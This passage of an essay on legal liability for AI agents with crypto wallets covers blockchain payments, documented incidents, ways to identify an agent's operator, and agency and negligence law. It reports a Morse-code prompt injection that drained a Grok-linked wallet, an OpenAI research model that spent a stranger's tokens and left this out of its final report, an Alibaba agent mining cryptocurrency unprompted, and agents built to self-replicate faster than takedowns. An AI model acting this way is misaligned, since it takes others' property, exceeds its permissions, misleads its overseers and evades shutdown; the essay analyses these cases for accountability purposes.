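# Who answers for harms caused by autonomous agents that control their own wallets

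## What it means for a software agent to hold its own money

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages and, increasingly, paying for things. Most agents that spend money do it through somebody's card or bank account, so there is an identifiable person or company behind every purchase. Some agents, though, control cryptocurrency, a kind of digital money that moves without a bank, and can spend it without a person approving each payment. Someone harmed by one of these agents needs a person or organisation that a court can order to pay. Finding one can be hard, because the money isn't tied to a name and the people who launched the agent may be anonymous or may have given up the power to control it.

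### One payment from start to finish

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger of balances and payments copied across many independent computers (nodes). Each balance is held at an address, a string of characters with no name attached. Each address has a private key, a secret number used to sign payments from it, and anyone who can use the key can move the money. A wallet is the software that holds the keys. In practice, an agent has its own money when its program can get a wallet to sign payments without a person stepping in. A person may still be able to step in, to a degree that varies from agent to agent.

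Suppose a trading agent needs a price feed that costs $20. Its wallet holds some ether, the native currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and some of a stablecoin, a token that a company issues and pegs to a currency, in this case the dollar. The stablecoin exists inside a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold and move funds by its own rules. The contract records how many tokens each address owns.

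The agent's language model outputs a short text command that calls the wallet with an amount and the seller's address. The wallet then builds a transaction that calls the stablecoin's contract to move 20 tokens and includes a small network fee in ether, and signs it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature against the agent's address, and nobody could have made it without the key. The wallet sends the signed transaction to one node, which passes it to the others. They check the signature and the balance, and one of them puts the transaction into the next block of the ledger. All of the nodes then run the contract's code, which subtracts 20 tokens from the agent's balance and adds them to the seller's. The payment is final once the nodes have settled on that block, usually within minutes.

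No one has asked who the payer is, or whether the payer is human. A bank would have asked. Because it keeps its customers' ledger, it can decline a payment, freeze an account or often reverse a transfer that went to the wrong place, and governments use that control to make banks identify their customers. No single party keeps a blockchain's ledger. The nodes apply the same checks to every transaction, and blocking or undoing a valid one would require control of most of the network. The seller can return the $20, but only by signing a new payment. After a theft in May 2026, CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* noted that once a wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer, recovering the money depends on counterparties, public pressure or law enforcement.

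There are exceptions. In a custodial wallet, a company holds the keys for its customer and can refuse to sign a transaction. Exchanges, where people turn crypto into ordinary money, often have to check their customers' identities. The issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze the tokens at a given address because it wrote that power into the contract. Ether has no issuer, so a court order can be much easier to enforce against stablecoins than against ether in the same wallet.

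### Why crypto is different in an agent's hands

Agents can also pay through cards and bank accounts, and several payment companies now offer this. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that crypto is different in kind because of four properties. Sovereignty means that no institution stands between the holder and the money, so nobody can halt a payment or close an account. Immutability means that the nodes do not erase or alter the payments and smart contracts they have accepted, so in most cases even a contract's creator cannot change it. Pseudonymity means that everyone can see the payments, but the ledger links them to addresses rather than identities. Trustless transactions are possible because a smart contract can hold a buyer's money and release it once the seller meets a coded condition, so the two sides don't have to trust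 each other or rely on a judge.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) identifies much the same features as relevant to AI: irreversible payments, accounts that anyone can open without identification, and programmable settlement. The survey is not quite independent support, since Juels co-edited it.

Marino and Juels derive three new kinds of harm from the four properties: Autonomy, Anonymity and Automaticity. They illustrate all three with an imagined agent whose owner tells it to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and which launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Autonomy is the difficulty of stopping or reversing the scheme. Nobody can take the contract off the blockchain, and it may go on collecting money from new victims after somebody has switched off the agent. Anonymity is the difficulty of tracing the scheme to the agent, or even telling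 that an agent was behind it, which also makes it hard to know how many similar schemes exist. Automaticity concerns the agent's ability to recruit people. It can post a reward in a smart contract for a task, criminal or innocent, and people will take it up because the payout is certain, perhaps without knowing that they are working for a program.

In their position paper, Marino and Juels concede that exchanges can unmask users, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, the public ledger helps investigators as well as thieves, and Ethereum has rolled back its history at least once. They also consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain harms with a new executor, and reply that agents add scale, a tendency to err, and a tendency to pursue intermediate goals, such as getting money, that nobody assigned. Whether this creates new technical dangers is debatable, but the change of executor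 matters a great deal for liability. An ordinary crypto fraud is committed by a person who meant to do it, however well hidden. The imagined pyramid scheme may result from nothing more than an owner's careless instruction, which makes legal claims that depend on what somebody knew or intended much harder to bring.

### What has gone wrong so far

The best-known case is Lobstar Wilde, an agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched in February 2026 with $50,000 in its wallet. Strangers then created a token in its name, without being asked, and gave the wallet 5% of the supply. On 22 February, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $320 in Solana's currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of the token, and published figures for the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traced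 the error to a crash. The agent's new session had no record of the gift, so after buying about $300 worth of tokens, the agent saw a balance of 52 million tokens and treated all of them as the purchase.

The $250,000 figure comes from the agent's own post, as Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports, and the $450,000 is Pash's round number. The best-founded figure is about $441,000, which SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives as the value of some 53 million tokens at the time of the transfer. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives the same amount. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and, according to SolanaFloor, reportedly got around $40,000 because there were so few buyers. Anyone who claims damages for a loss in a thinly traded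 token will face the same gap between quoted value and sale proceeds. The owner did not end up poorer, because publicity increased trading in the token, the fees went to the agent's wallet, and within days it held over $300,000.

AIXBT, an agent that posts market commentary, lost 55.5 ether to a thief on 18 March 2025. At 2 a.m. UTC, the attacker got into the dashboard its team used to run it and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent sent the ether away. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200, and The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) at about $100,000. The team then paused the dashboard and moved the keys, which means people had control of this supposedly autonomous agent throughout.

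Bankr, a service that trades crypto on instructions posted to X, had automatically set up a wallet for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026, a user sent that wallet a membership token, which unlocked transfers, and then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. The translation was an order to Bankr's bot to pay out 3 billion DRB tokens, and the bot did so. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. It is unclear whose loss this was. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. About 80% of the money went back to Bankr. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists holders of the DRB token among those allegedly harmed, presumably because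 the recipient sold the tokens soon afterwards.

Apart from those token holders' losses, the losses in all three cases fell on the agent's owner, its team or whoever had a claim to its wallet. Contracts often settle who bears such losses. Finder read the disclosures of five trading platforms that offer AI agents to retail customers (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Responsibility is less clear when a contract doesn't cover the loss. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, notes that no rule yet decides who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but misreads what its user wanted. Unlike the customers in either situation, a stranger whom an agent injures has not agreed to any terms or chosen to use the agent.

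There are far fewer documented cases of harm to strangers so far, and the clearest one involved almost no money. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a trading app on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have little real value, and needed tokens for the network fees. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that after failing to get free tokens, the model wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases (sets of words that unlock a wallet), found one with enough tokens and charged the fees to it. According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value. It didn't mention this in its final report, and OpenAI, which had the complete logs, discovered it only in an audit on 25 September.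 The wallet's holder would have seen a payment to the network but nothing linking it to OpenAI.

Webull mentions a proposed class action in which investors allege that human insiders controlled user funds that promoters had advertised as autonomous and AI-run. In published reports so far, no agent acting on its own has caused strangers to lose large sums through a wallet it controlled.

### How far an agent can run without people

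That may not last, because the means for an agent to earn, spend and keep running have improved quickly. Marino and Juels recount the famous example from 2024, in which an agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke token, GOAT, and promoted the token until the holding was worth over $1 million. In 2026 Lobstar Wilde went further by drawing a continuing income from trading fees and spending part of it on hiring people. pashpashpash describes how the agent paid strangers $500 each to carry out errands in Washington, Málaga and Utah, and turned down three others who had faked their evidence. People also give agents capital directly. DXRG (2026), a company that runs a trading contest between agents, announced in February 2026 that more than 1,500 traders had entrusted them with $6.1 million.

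An agent may obtain cryptocurrency even if nobody gives it any. Researchers at Alibaba found that ROME, an experimental agent they were developing, had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. It used graphics processors meant for its own training, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Together with the Sepolia episode, this means that withholding a wallet from an agent does not guarantee that it will never obtain cryptocurrency.

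Supporting tools have also multiplied. Coinbase's AgentKit lets an agent manage a wallet and publish smart contracts, and a payment standard named x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. More important for liability, the software project ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis together let developers run an agent inside sealed hardware on a decentralised network. Marino and Juels cite this arrangement as a way for agents themselves to become decentralised. The extreme case is the operatorless agent, which nobody can currently direct, change or stop.

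Nobody has yet documented a wealthy agent that operates with no person in the background, though all the parts needed to build one are available now. Allen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of joining AI to crypto, but they consider it an open research question which of these threats are realistic, and they judge that the integration of the two technologies is still at a very early stage. Agents that fund themselves for a while with somebody in the background do exist. Lobstar Wilde had an income, but it sat idle for more than six hours after its crash until its creator noticed and restarted it. Mainstream products keep people more closely involved. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires a person to approve every purchase, though Wagman expects that safeguard to be dropped.

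### What it takes to answer for harm

Four conditions must be met for a victim to be compensated for harm caused by an agent.

To recover a loss, a victim needs a legal person to sue, meaning a human or an entity, such as a company, that the law lets own property, sue and be sued. A legal rule, called a ground of liability, must make that person responsible for the loss. The rule might apply because the person acted carelessly, broke a promise, sold a defective product, or has a relationship, such as employer and employee, in which the law makes one person pay for another's wrongs. A connection with the agent is not enough on its own. A court must also have power over the person, which in practice means that the victim can identify them, deliver the legal papers and sue in a place whose orders bind them. Finally, the person must have assets that the court can reach. A defendant without such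 assets is judgment-proof, meaning that the victim can win the case but collect nothing.

A reachable party is a legal person who can be identified, served with papers, ordered to act and made to pay. A party can meet some of these conditions and not others. An anonymous developer with a fortune in crypto may be liable on every legal theory and still be out of reach. A student who launched an agent under their own name is easy to sue but has no money to pay damages.

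A court cannot give judgment against a software agent because software is not a legal person today, though some scholars propose changing that. For the same reason, an agent does not legally own the money in its wallet. It has technical control of the key, but the money belongs to some legal person or is in dispute between several, and determining who owns it may take a separate lawsuit.

An invented case illustrates these requirements. One developer launches a trading agent with its own wallet, and the agent causes 500 strangers to lose $2 million, an average of $4,000 each. When the losses come to light, the wallet holds $250,000 in a stablecoin whose issuer can freeze it and $150,000 in ether. Assuming no legal costs, the victims would recover an average of $800 each, or 20 cents on the dollar, if they could seize everything in the wallet, and $500 each if they could get only the stablecoin.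 To be fully repaid, they would need at least another $1.6 million from the assets of some legal person. The obvious candidate is the developer, who built and launched the agent, but the facts given don't establish whether anyone knows the developer's name, whether the developer can still stop the agent, or whether the developer has $1.6 million.

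## Working out who controls the agent

Victims rarely know at first who controls the agent that harmed them. The 500 people who lost money to the hypothetical trading agent would have a list of payments, the agent's wallet address and perhaps the X account that promoted it. They would have to trace the address to the agent, then find out who controls it. How much control that person has affects what victims can claim and whether anyone can stop the agent before it does more damage.

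### Four degrees of control

A person has the most control over an agent when they approve every payment, as with ChatGPT Wallet. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the agent never gets the actual card details. The card's issuer also knows who the customer is.

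A looser arrangement lets the agent pay on its own within limits that a person can change. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes limits that may include a spending cap or an expiry date on the key. Turnkey, a company that manages keys for software developers, can enforce such rules at the moment of signing. It keeps the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that outside software cannot read, and the agent can only request signatures, according to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026). Whoever sets the rules controls the agent's spending without approving each payment. The wallet's balance can also limit spending. Users of PayBox, a tool from the crypto payments company MoonPay, load a wallet for Claude or ChatGPT from a bank account or with crypto, Fortune (2026) reports.

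Consumer products seem to be moving towards this looser arrangement. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a possible future in which coding agents buy computing and other services within limits users set.

Other agents decide for themselves what to sign, but a person can still switch them off or alter them. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, open-source software in which the language model either controls the private key directly or has delegated authority to sign. Whoever runs the program can shut it down. Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT also belong in this group, since people stepped in after the crash and the theft.

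Nobody can sign for an operatorless agent, change it or stop it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners have died, describes how this could work. The agent generates its own key inside a TEE, so that not even the deployer can extract it, and buys its computing from a decentralised network. No complete example exists yet, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts Terminal of Truths and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete, as partial cases. Most agents of this kind depend on one source of income, typically issuing joke tokens, which a platform can cut off by changing its rules. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also cites a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only about 2.5% of freelance projects, but models have improved a great deal since then.

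It can be hard to work out who controls a real agent because signing its transactions, changing its code and shutting it down are separate powers. A deployer who cannot extract a sealed key may still be able to update the code that uses it, and so get the agent to sign anything. Someone who can only cancel the hosting account can stop the agent, however much money it holds, but cannot pay victims from its wallet. In the invented case, that person could prevent further losses but could not hand over any of the $400,000.

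### Questions for an investigator

Six questions help to establish who has which powers.

| Question | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who launched it? | Hosting account, code repository, the transaction that created its contract or registry entry | A platform may have launched it for a customer |
| Who funded it? | Incoming payments on the ledger, and customer files at any exchange they came from | Strangers can send an agent money unasked |
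| Who pays for its computing? | Bills from the hosting company and the model provider | The agent may pay its own bills |
| Who can change its code? | Lists of permissions, login records, upgrade powers in a smart contract | An edit history omits people who had access but never used it |
| Who holds a copy of the key? | Records of the key service, backups, the design of any sealed hardware | A signature looks the same whoever makes it |
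| Who receives its profits? | Outgoing payments, payout addresses, revenue-sharing contracts | An investor may take profits without having any control |

Anyone can read the ledger, so investigators can start tracing the agent's funding and profits at once. Companies hold most of the other records privately. Regulators can often demand these records, but private victims usually need a court's help to get them. In the United States, victims who don't know the name of the person responsible can often sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for permission to subpoena a hosting company or an exchange.

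No single answer proves who controls an agent. The strangers who gave Lobstar Wilde its tokens gained no control over it. In the Grok case, three different parties set up the wallet, ran the chatbot and triggered the payment. The evidence is much stronger when several answers identify the same person. If one exchange account had provided the trading agent's first funds and was still receiving its profits, and the account's owner was also billed for hosting, the victims would have a good candidate for the operator.

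The profit trail may be especially useful for agents that support themselves. Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent that copies itself could divide its income. Each copy can keep everything it earns, all the copies can share a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy can keep what it needs and pay part of the surplus as a kind of tax into a wallet shared with the developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since developers will want the income. A developer with access to a shared wallet can also hinder the agent by withdrawing the money. Under the tax arrangement, the developer may profit from an agent without being able to stop it.

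### Operators behind "fully autonomous" agents

An agent that technical writing calls "fully autonomous" can easily have an operator, which a victim might not realize. Mao and colleagues rank financial agents on four levels. At the top level, an agent runs a portfolio with nobody overseeing individual transactions, but humans still set its goals and constraints. The scale measures how much people intervene, and a court will also want to know whether they could have intervened.

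Variant's *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (February 2025), a legal note from a firm that invests in such projects, observed that most agents then in use were not fully autonomous and that their developers could modify them. A theft from AIXBT the following month revealed that it was one of these agents, though agents have gained more freedom since. Allen and colleagues make a similar criticism of crypto in general, where many projects are "decentralized in name only". Crashes and thefts can reveal a hidden operator because they give the operator a reason to step in.

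If a developer claims that nobody can interfere with an agent because it runs in sealed hardware, an investigator needs to read the agent's code to check. The hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), can issue a certificate, known as an attestation, that a particular piece of code is running inside it. But as Allen and colleagues explain, the certificate alone can't establish that secret code has any particular property. Code that lets the developer install updates could get an equally valid certificate.

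### What identity and authorisation records prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed records called mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, users approve the exact purchase if they are present, or approve constraints in advance, tied to the agent's key, if they are away. When the user is away, the agent signs the final purchase with that key, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase meets the constraints. The screen where the user gives consent must not depend on a language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

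In a dispute, the mandates and their receipts are evidence of what the user and each company saw. They can establish that someone authorised the agent and within what limits, but they don't always identify that person. The protocol also accepts signatures from approved agent providers, and the investigator may then have to ask the provider for the user's name. The specification doesn't define how long companies must keep these records or how to retrieve them.

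Wagman points out that a valid signature also does not show whether the agent judged well. In his example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The records would all be in order, because the user authorised the spending and every merchant delivered. Strangers harmed by an agent may have even less evidence, because a mandate documents a purchase from a merchant, and an agent that sends crypto straight from its own wallet need not create one.

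*ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard, provides a public registry of agents. Each registered agent has a unique token, and under the standard, whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it. The registry records the owner as a blockchain address, which may belong to anyone, and owning the token does not prove that someone can change the agent's code. The payout address is more informative. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the deployed version, nobody can switch the payout address to a new wallet without a signature from that wallet. A change is therefore good evidence that whoever controlled the new wallet agreed to the link.

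Xiong and colleagues examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found that most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one contact address for the agent. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, partly because platforms register agents for other people. An entry may therefore lead to a platform instead of the deployer, though the platform may know who its customer is.

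The registry's ratings are weak evidence of whether an agent is trustworthy, and they don't identify who runs it. More than 98% of them include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026), and Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of posting one on Ethereum at about five cents. The registry also doesn't limit spending. The text of ERC-8004 leaves payments out, although Mao and colleagues describe the standard as including spending limits.

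"Know Your Agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Wagman explains that they currently mean verifying whose agent is acting and what it has authority to do. He wants them to also cover whether the agent used that authority as intended. Even the narrower check would help a victim a great deal, but only if the agent dealt with a business that performed it and kept the result. Practice is far from uniform. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI and agents had reached final status.

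Identity checks at exchanges are better established. Allen and colleagues trace them to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, which classed exchanges, but not ordinary users of cryptocurrency, as money transmitters. Oversight has therefore concentrated on the points where people swap crypto for ordinary money. An agent that holds its own key and pays others directly can avoid those points, and Qu and colleagues note that some providers of AI models and cloud computing accept crypto. If money does pass through an exchange, the exchange's records identify the account holder, who may be the deployer, an investor, or someone who sold the agent a service.

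### When nobody is operating the agent

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for one that cannot be shut down. It may also have a wallet, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might launch such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. The definition doesn't rule out an operator, since a person could still direct the agent or receive its profits.

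Qu and colleagues set out two conditions for an agent to keep going without people. Its expected revenue must cover its operating costs, including model use, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Once it meets this condition, it no longer needs a person to pay its bills, but a hosting company can still close its account. To survive that, it must start new copies faster than others can remove them:

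$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto outside servers, but not all of them. Identity verification was a particular obstacle. Newer models may do better, but any identity check that still works slows the copying and may leave a record of a person who helped.

Regulators have tended to pursue whoever runs a crypto service, so an agent without an operator is awkward for them. Allen and colleagues interpret the argument in the criminal cases over Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of funds, as based on maintaining the service, not on writing its unchangeable contracts. They ask whom such enforcement would reach if no human directs an agent's transactions. A rule that applies only to current operators might reach nobody. But a claim based on carelessness at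 launch does not need a current operator, so it is still worth finding out who launched and funded the agent.

### Where the search fails

An investigator may trace the agent to a deployer who never used a real name. The ledger preserves the payments, but they may not reveal who the deployer is if the investigator cannot connect any of them to a company with customer records. Qu and colleagues expect some people to release agents with independent wallets as experiments, much as Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator released Bitcoin. If the deployer takes no profits, the investigator also has no profits to trace.

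Sometimes the person can be identified but is dead or bankrupt. Creditors can generally claim against a dead person's estate or in a bankruptcy, but they face deadlines and share whatever is left, and the agent may cause new harm after the case has closed. The heirs may not know that the agent exists, and they could not stop it if its key is sealed and nobody else has access. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* adds that running out of money need not permanently stop such an agent, because anyone can revive it with a small payment. Whoever pays would be funding the agent without gaining any control over it.

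An agent can also keep running after its maker loses interest. Qu and colleagues warn that as an agent changes its strategies and copies itself, its behaviour may move so far from the original design that a harmful act becomes very difficult to trace to a human author. Victims would have to show that the copy that harmed them descended from the deployer's agent, perhaps through shared code or payment history. They would also have to show that the deployer is legally responsible for what the copy did, and that depends on which claim they bring.

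## Claims against the person who deployed or used the agent

The usual first defendant is the deployer, who launched the agent. If someone else was instructing the agent when it caused the harm, that person may be a defendant too. Victims need a legal basis for holding one of them liable, and most proposals start from agency law, the rules that make one person answer for what another does on their behalf. Agency law fits software badly, and scholars disagree about what rules should apply where it doesn't fit.

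### How one person answers for another

An agent in the legal sense, or legal agent, is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that is not itself binding. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the relationship arises when the principal indicates that the legal agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees.

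Suppose a coffee importer employs a buyer and tells her to spend up to $10,000 on a shipment. If she orders $9,000 worth, the importer has to pay because she had actual authority, meaning that she reasonably believed, from what he told her, that he wanted her to place the order. An order for $12,000 might also bind him if he had introduced her to the seller as his head of purchasing, because the seller could then reasonably believe that she was free to spend that much. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

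Apparent authority has to come from something the principal did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a man with an email address at the company Recovery Express bought railcars for scrap with a $115,757.36 cheque that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because the court held that an email address alone doesn't show that its holder can make such a purchase for the company. An AI agent's profile that names a company would be even weaker evidence if the company had no part in writing it.

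Now suppose the buyer knocks down a cyclist on her way to the seller. The cyclist has no contract with anyone, so the buyer's authority to spend doesn't matter. The cyclist can rely instead on a separate rule, respondeat superior, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer wasn't careless. The scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call this a frolic, and a weekend trip in the company van would probably be one.

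Under both rules, the principal's right of control matters more than any benefit they expect. DeMott's example is *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a commercial sponsor had given a website's operator $8,000 but had no right to decide what the operator published. The court held that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's posts. By the same reasoning, an investor who takes a share of an AI agent's profits but cannot direct the agent has a good argument that they are not its principal.

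### Why software doesn't fit

According to comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes that the words "At present" qualify that classification and leave room for a different answer later. Powell thinks the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed steps, and that the description no longer fits systems that can handle unexpected events. Powell proposes recognising such systems as persons, which is a much bigger step than reading the comment narrowly.

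A legal agent must agree to act and be capable of owing duties. Respondeat superior also makes an employer liable only for an employee's wrong, and a program that owes nobody a duty of care cannot breach one. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, describes the more general difficulty that liability requires an injurious act and only people act.

DeMott, writing before today's AI agents existed, compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way its user did not anticipate, agency law treats it like any other faulty tool, and the user cannot excuse the malfunction as a frolic. Losing that excuse doesn't by itself make the user liable to a stranger. Similarly, the owner of a van isn't ordinarily liable for every accident that involves it. The injured person has to show that somebody drove, maintained or lent it carelessly, or rely on a special liability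 rule.

### Contracts that an agent makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, covers contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates or responds to transactions without review by an individual. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only when the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", according to the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*.

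E-SIGN doesn't define that condition. Under UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was the person's act, and an order from a computer counts as the act of the person who programmed it to reorder stock. That person can try to rebut this with evidence of forgery or a break-in. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they expected courts to interpret "electronic agent" with that in mind.

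UETA lets a human who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent escape the deal if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The human must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning whatever they received, and not have benefited from it. No such rule protects the user of an agent that makes the mistake itself. Unless the two sides had agreed on a check that would have caught the error, the user has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake, and by then the payment from the agent's wallet may be irreversible.

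UETA and E-SIGN work because the user chose to trade through a program and the other party relied on the deal. They remove the objection that no human read the terms. UETA applies only to transactions between two or more persons, and E-SIGN leaves most other rights and duties unchanged. Neither statute helps someone who lost money because of the agent but never dealt with it.

### Carelessness in launching or supervising

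People who have no contract with the defendant usually sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Courts can decide these claims without a theory of what an AI agent is, because the wrong is something a person did, such as launching the agent without testing it, giving it a reckless instruction or ignoring warning signs.

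A well-known way to judge carelessness, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a spending cap would have cost a deployer $10,000 in lost profits and reduced the chance of a $2 million loss by two percentage points. The cap would have reduced the expected loss by $40,000, so leaving it out looks careless. Nobody has reliable figures for a new agent, so the two sides would argue about test results, earlier incidents and what other deployers do.

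Failing to supervise an agent can also be careless. In the Sepolia episode, OpenAI had the complete logs for three months before an audit found that its model had spent a stranger's test tokens. If the tokens had been valuable, the stranger could have argued that OpenAI should have read the logs sooner.

An agent's autonomy complicates the question of foreseeability. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects AI developers to argue that they could not have foreseen a harm because the agent caused it in a novel or obscure way. Abungu rejects this argument as a misallocation of responsibility. Existing law partly supports that position, since courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. After the Lobstar Wilde and Grok wallet incidents, a deployer would struggle to claim that nobody could imagine an agent misreading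 its balance or obeying a hostile message. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

Some losses will occur even when everyone has been careful. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so wider use inevitably brings some harm. Under negligence law, the victim bears a loss that reasonable care would not have prevented. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore asks whether negligence is adequate for agents whose risks to third parties cannot be eliminated by reasonable care.

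For wallets, I think foreseeability gets too much attention compared with a duller obstacle.

 

Abungu writes about personal injury, and Ramakrishnan, who offers a qualified defence of negligence law for AI models, also describes tort law as a way to govern risks of physical injury. But an agent with a wallet mostly costs people money, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover it in negligence. Courts make exceptions, for instance when a business supplies false information to a limited group of people who it expects will rely on it. A victim is also in a better position if an agent took their tokens directly from a wallet, since that is interference with property.

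### Treating the agent like an employee

Under the employer's rule (respondeat superior), a victim would not have to prove that the deployer was careless. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for this rule by rejecting the alternatives. At common law, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm its dangerous nature causes, but the owner of a pet is strictly liable only after learning that it is dangerous. Lior objects that nobody can sort opaque AI systems into wild and tame. She adds that people build AI systems to serve human purposes, whereas animals have their own. Parents are liable for a child's acts only if they knew of a harmful tendency and failed to act, and with AI it's unclear who the parent would be. Lior concludes that agency is the best analogy and that respondeat superior follows from it.

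In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) argues that a corporation should be liable for an algorithm it "employs" as it would be for a human employee. A corporation employs an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. Diamantis worries that companies are already automating work to reduce their liability, since the existing rules assume human staff. The proposal as written covers corporations but not lone developers, though the reasoning could extend to individuals. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for any such scheme and finds that most existing models fail them.

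The employment analogy has a disadvantage for victims, because it lets the employer argue that the agent acted outside the scope of its employment. The Sepolia model spent the stranger's tokens to finish its assigned task, much as a driver might steal fuel to complete a delivery, and an employer would have trouble disowning that. But ROME, an Alibaba agent, mined cryptocurrency with processors meant for its training. It's hard to identify any purpose of Alibaba's that the mining served, so Alibaba could call it a frolic. Alibaba couldn't use that defence under DeMott's view that software is a tool.

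### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Fraud, for example, generally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If an agent generates a false statement that its deployer never hears about, the deployer lacks that state of mind, and the program arguably has no state of mind at all.

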